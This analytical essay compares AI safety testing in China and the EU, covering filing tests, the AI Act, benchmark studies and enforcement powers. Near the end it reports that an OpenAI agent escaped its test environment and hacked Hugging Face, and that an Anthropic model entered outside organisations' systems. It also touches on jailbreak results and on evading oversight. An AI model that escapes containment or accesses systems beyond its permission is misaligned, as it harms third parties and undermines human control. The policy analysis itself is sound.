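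Filings rose from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October. More companies may have applied, officials may have worked faster, or the tests may have become easier to pass. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. This share isn't a pass rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

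One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may keep doing this for a long time. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Sabio writes that delays often happen because the product doesn't match the paperwork, for example when a safeguard described in the safety report is missing from the version that officials try. If so, officials find some faults through testing that the developer's own report omits.

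Angela Huyue Zhang describes this system as a registration, while Matt Sheehan argues that it works more like a licence, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description better fits the lawyers' accounts, in which a company can't launch until officials approve the chatbot's answers.

A filing number doesn't identify the version that officials tested. ChinaTalk reports that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are different models, share one entry.

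### Do the tests make services safer?

The tests probably change how models answer, because companies retrain their models until officials accept them. But the CAC publishes no scores from before and after this retraining, so outsiders can't measure the change. They also can't easily separate the effect of the tests from that of the content rules, because a Chinese company that feared punishment for a political answer would probably censor its chatbot even without a filing test.

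Evidence of less harm is even harder to find. The Ministry of Public Security inspected filed models and services in 2026, and 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports its conclusions. Most operators had concentrated on reducing wrong output from their models, but had no verifiable control over the output or over how data moved and who used it. Some had bought security equipment they didn't use or adopted rules they didn't follow. The ministry called filing an entry procedure and warned companies not to treat it as proof of safety. It gave no figures, so it is unclear how common each fault was. The findings still matter because they come from a ministry that helped issue the Interim Measures and concern services that had passed.

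The CAC has also had to correct filed services. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that regulators told the operators of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and ERNIE, to check them for content harmful to minors. This was part of a campaign that began in April 2026. The campaign's targets include unfiled models and weak filters, according to 经济日报's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026).

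The campaign's results are difficult to interpret. The reported number of illegal items removed was over 6 million in July, but the September figure, which covered the whole campaign to date, was 5.61 million. The two totals probably count different things. Even a consistent count could rise either because there was more harmful content or because officials searched harder.

Passing the tests doesn't make a model resistant to attack either. DeepSeek has a filing, yet one of its models complied with nearly all of CAISI's malicious requests when CAISI used jailbreaks. This doesn't contradict the filing, because the Chinese standard doesn't require a jailbreaking test and CAISI ran the downloaded model without the filters that DeepSeek uses in its own service.

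Those filters may do much of the political censoring. A reader of Bit Wise's explainer reported that DeepSeek refused a direct question but answered an indirect one in detail. On the most sensitive subject, it began to answer, then deleted the text. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the model could still produce the answer and that another part of the application removed it. Researchers could test this by putting the same political questions to the downloaded model and the Chinese service, and checking the answers for omissions as well as refusals.

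Whether the system seems successful depends partly on what one wants from it. Its defenders can point out that officials try a chatbot before the public does and can hold back its release, which the British institute has no legal power to do. The published numbers also give small companies a definite target. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost, which suggests the government wants to control the industry without stifling it.

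Critics object that the system presents political censorship as safety. The details of the standard give this objection considerable support. The keyword list and the refusal test cover only political content and discrimination, and the standard requires more keywords for types of political content than for discrimination. It also has requirements on privacy and copyright, but a model can do badly on them and still pass.

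The system also leaves out the most severe risks. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to create biological weapons. The 2025 standard dropped that passage, and none of its tests measures such capabilities. The same committee, TC260, made preventing loss of control one of the principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). Officials already have access to models before launch, so they could add capability evaluations to the existing filing procedure. These evaluations would require different experts and much more time per model, which would be hard to find now that more than 60 services complete the procedure each month.

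## Can Europe's legal duties be turned into tests?

Unlike the Chinese standard, the European Union's AI Act sets almost no pass marks. Providers of high-risk applications must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, severe threats to health, safety or democracy across the Union). These requirements include no numbers, so testers have to choose the pass marks themselves.

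### Who must test what

Suppose a company in Munich sells a program that ranks job applicants, built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is responsible for the model, and the Munich company for the program. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company will need a conformity assessment, a formal procedure to show that the program meets the Act's requirements.

| Who | Main duties that involve testing | Start |
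|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, including evaluation results | August 2, 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, try to make it fail, reduce systemic risks and protect it from cyberattacks | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk application in a listed field, such as education or employment | Manage risks, examine the data, keep logs, allow human oversight, reach an appropriate level of accuracy | December 2, 2027 |
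| Provider of high-risk AI built into a regulated product | The same | August 2, 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A regulator can check this number fairly easily, but it measures computation rather than danger. A small model trained specifically for hacking could be more dangerous than a large general one, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

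The duties for high-risk applications were due to start on August 2, 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates in the table come from the law firm Garrigues.

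### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It also lists abilities and tendencies that can contribute to these risks, such as planning far ahead and colluding with other AI systems.

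Under the code, developers should evaluate their models to at least the state of the art. They can use question sets, red teaming, uplift studies or simulations, and should try to bring out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. They should usually have independent outsiders evaluate the model too. Because the state of the art advances, a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027, even if the rules stay the same.

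The code lets developers set their own pass marks. Before testing, each developer defines tiers of risk based on measurable abilities and explains which tier it considers acceptable. One might decide to hold back a model that raises novices' success at a harmless planning task from 20% to 30%, while another might accept a rise to 40%. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can then check whether each developer kept to its own limit. But a cautious developer is more likely to break its limit than a careless one, because it sets a stricter limit, so the AI Office also has to judge the limits themselves.

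### From a principle to a score

COMPL-AI was an early attempt to turn the Act's requirements into numerical tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI searched the law for anything testers could measure in a language model.

They started from six ethical principles in the Act. One is "technical robustness and safety". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, and the team called this requirement "cyberattack resilience". For a model on its own, they took it to mean resistance to prompts that override its instructions. They chose two existing benchmarks, one of which has 14 scenarios where the model must keep to a rule while a user tries to make it break the rule. Each benchmark gives a score from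 0 to 1. The team averaged the benchmarks to score each requirement, the requirements to score each principle, and the principles to get a total. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models:

| Principle | Scores for its requirements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability 0.90; cyberattack resilience 0.77 | 0.83 |
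| Privacy and data governance | No copyright infringement 1.00; user privacy 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | Capabilities 0.89; interpretability 0.98; disclosing that it is an AI 0.97; traceability 0 | 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias 0.86; absence of discrimination 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Total | | 0.84 |

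The sixth principle, human oversight, has no score because the team found that it imposes no technical requirement on the model itself.

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the twelve models. The lowest total was 0.72, and the small models did badly on robustness. Developers have long since replaced all twelve, so the scores are out of date, but the problems with the method would also affect a test of today's models.

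Traceability means that software can recognise the model's text as machine-made. All twelve models scored 0 because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A perfect watermark would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's total from 0.84 to 0.89, even with no change in the accuracy or bias of its answers. Every model scored 1 on user privacy because the test looked for particular people's details without access to the training data and found nothing. That perfect score mainly shows that the test was weak.

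Missing tests also affected the ranking. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.64 for transparency, against GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71, but the team had no interpretability result for Claude and averaged its scores on the other three requirements. If Claude had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 for interpretability, its transparency score would have been 0.72, and the two models would have tied overall.

Some of the tests have weak construct validity because they measure something other than the legal duty. The Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 questions that invite the model to claim it is human. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, scored only 0.36, but a company using it could still meet the duty with a clear notice above the chat window. The interpretability score measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful, but a rejected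 applicant couldn't learn from it why the Munich program ranked her fortieth.

The team found no adequate test for two requirements, explainability and corrigibility. A model's explanations of its own answers are unreliable. Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, depends heavily on the application and on the people who run it.

Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that none of the models complied with the Act. They based this conclusion mainly on missing documentation about training, because the Act sets no score that a model must reach. They warn that COMPL-AI is not an official audit and that, without agreed standards, its results can't settle whether a model complies.

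### What common benchmarks leave out

COMPL-AI covers much of the Act but few of the severe risks in the code of practice. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in well-known benchmarks bear on those risks. It uses 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched each question with the code's 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with experts' labels (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies). The code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the four risks, so the researchers decided this themselves.

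| Systemic risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 on manipulating or deceiving people |
| CBRN attacks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

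The 88% for manipulation is misleading because it consists mostly of ordinary factual questions. The researchers counted these as tests of hallucination, and hallucination as part of manipulation, so a wrong answer about a treaty's date would count as evidence about a model's power to manipulate voters. Most of the 844 questions on loss of control come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still hide its actions from the people supervising it.

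The gaps are real, but the study probably exaggerates them. Its six benchmarks exclude SecureBio, a biology test that the study lists and that OpenAI and Anthropic used. They also exclude state institutes' cyber exercises and uplift studies. "Zero coverage" therefore describes only a handful of general benchmarks, not everything developers do. The study also counts 115,700 MMLU questions, which is exactly the sum of 99,842 practice questions that testers don't use for scoring and the benchmark's other 15,858.

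The check against experts reveals little about the rarest subjects. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern CBRN knowledge, a random sample of 597 would most likely contain none, so the experts could hardly tell whether Gemini had missed any. MMLU has a section on virology, and a judge with a broader definition of CBRN knowledge might have counted many more questions.

Even so, a developer can't meet the code's requirements with familiar benchmark scores. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because abilities such as evading oversight show up in what an agent does with tools over many steps.

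### Standards that give companies legal cover

The EU plans to fill in some of the Act's vague terms with harmonised standards, technical documents that the bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity". An authority that believes the Munich company's program breaks the Act would have to show why the standard wasn't enough.

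The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. The European Commission's request for the standards refers to Articles 9 to 15, whose subjects include risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight and accuracy. A company can prove compliance without using a standard, but this usually takes more work.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard describes a quality management system, meaning a company's procedures for designing, checking and changing its products. Good procedures make mistakes less likely, but auditing them doesn't measure how often the program ranks applicants wrongly.

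Other standards are further behind. A draft on managing AI risks went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a framework for trustworthy AI as still under development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let some standards skip the final vote if members approve the draft. They address members' comments on those standards only in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)), so companies may get legal protection from a text with known faults.

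### Combining documents, measurements and judgement

Germany has tried a different approach for applications below the Act's high-risk level. MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative run by the engineering academy acatech, developed a voluntary quality standard for them. An assessor first works out which values matter for the product, such as reliability, transparency or non-discrimination. Each value has criteria, each criterion has indicators, and the assessor looks for observable evidence on each indicator.

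The evidence can take several forms. For a chatbot that helps customers of an electricity company, the assessor might read the procedure for reporting mistakes, measure how many of 300 answers about tariffs are right, and judge whether the warnings are clear to an elderly customer. The measurement can reveal a fault that the company's documents don't mention, and the assessor can learn from the documents who will fix it. But the assessor needs a rule for combining the evidence. If good paperwork can make up for wrong answers about tariffs, the overall result has the same weakness as COMPL-AI's average. Two assessors may also disagree about whether the warnings are clear.

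### Can a language model check compliance?

Expert judgement is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing a system under the Act can take up to two and a half days of work and cost up to €7,500. The researchers tested whether language models could do part of this work.

Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Between them, the systems had eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act. They told the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to build violations into the rest. Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts, three people to each, from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

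Ten language models did the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, within one point of their median on all but seven excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini marked 54% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed with the experts less on every other measure.

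The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it would have been 0.786 without two of them, one unusually strict and one unusually generous. For one credit-scoring system, the marks were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a language model that also gave a 1 would have been four points off, even if the dissenting expert had noticed a violation the others missed. High agreement with the median shows that a model can predict this group's usual opinion. No court had decided any of the cases, so the study can't show who was right.

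The excerpts were also easier for a language model to mark than a real file would be. Another language model had written them, and each dealt with a single article. A real file may run to hundreds of pages, and a test result in one chapter may contradict a promise in another. The assessor may also have to check whether the file is true. If the Munich company writes that a recruiter reviews every rejection, the assessor can verify that only through logs or interviews. A language model could still help by pointing out missing documents and suspicious passages, as long as the assessor doesn't stop inspecting the file because the model judged it leniently.

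### Auditing all year round

A product can change soon after it is assessed, so the European standards institute ETSI has specified a procedure called Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute whose experts helped write it, the procedure replaces one-off audits with continuous evidence collection and automated checks while the system is in use.

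In the recruitment example, software could record every change to the model and its instructions, run a fixed set of applications through the program each week, and compare the shortlisting rates of men and women. If a rate crossed a limit, the company would investigate and the auditor would see the result. This would catch a harmful update much sooner than an audit every two years.

Frequent testing makes it harder to choose the limits. Suppose each weekly check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93% (1 − 0.95^52). Requiring stronger evidence for each alarm would lower that chance but delay the discovery of real faults. The auditor would still have to visit occasionally to check whether recruiters understand the rankings or simply accept them.

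### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models, including those on training summaries. The office can also test the models itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it does this.

The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and its internal state during a test. This can include every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer stop logging what the testers do, which would help keep a question bank private. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with developers in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation. Before it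 fines a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

On paper, these powers go well beyond those of the British institute, which depends on developers' consent. Using the powers takes skilled people. Agence Europe, a news agency, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The European Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

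The first prominent cases began with written questions. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

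*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents outside the AI Office's authority, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an unplanned escape counts as such a test.

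The answer may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale, because the exemption covers only the time before that. A broad exemption would leave developers free to run their most dangerous experiments without supervision, and people whose systems an agent hacks during a test are harmed just the same. But under a narrow exemption, companies could be punished for looking for dangerous abilities and might then look less hard. The AI Office could reduce that problem by penalising poor containment instead of alarming test results.

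### Should the law use words or numbers?

Guldimann and colleagues point out that lawmakers deliberately leave terms vague so judges can fit them to the case. Singapore sets no common pass mark because the accuracy a product needs depends on its use. Fixed numbers also go out of date, and companies can train their models to meet them. In China, a model can meet a fixed pass mark while failing every question on a subject.

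In a recent example of flexible wording, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce fake intimate images of real people, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If the law had instead allowed one such image per 10,000 attempts, a system could pass a test with random prompts even though one prompt, shared online, worked every time. The flexible wording lets a regulator act against such a system.

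But vague words cause problems for companies that want to obey the law. If the Munich company's program agrees with experienced recruiters 88% of the time, nobody can tell the company in advance whether that is "appropriate". A large competitor can pay lawyers to argue that its own 85% is enough, while a small company may give up on the product. National authorities will supervise most high-risk applications, and those in Germany and Portugal could reach different conclusions about the same program. With a published threshold, both companies would face the same standard, and outsiders could check the decision.

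Numerical requirements seem most suitable where people agree on what to count and each mistake does about the same harm. For example, a standard could require complete logs for 99% of rankings. It is harder to set a number for accuracy, because EN 18286 and its accompanying standards are meant to work across sectors, and no single figure would suit both exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Separate standards for each use could contain accuracy figures, but they would take years to write, and the general standards are already late.

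Until then, providers of high-risk applications could follow the procedure that the code of practice sets out for model developers, which is to choose a limit before testing, publish the reasons for it and let the regulator object. The Munich company might measure how often recruiters disagree with one another and require its program to do at least as well. However, the recruiters may share a bias that this comparison would not reveal.
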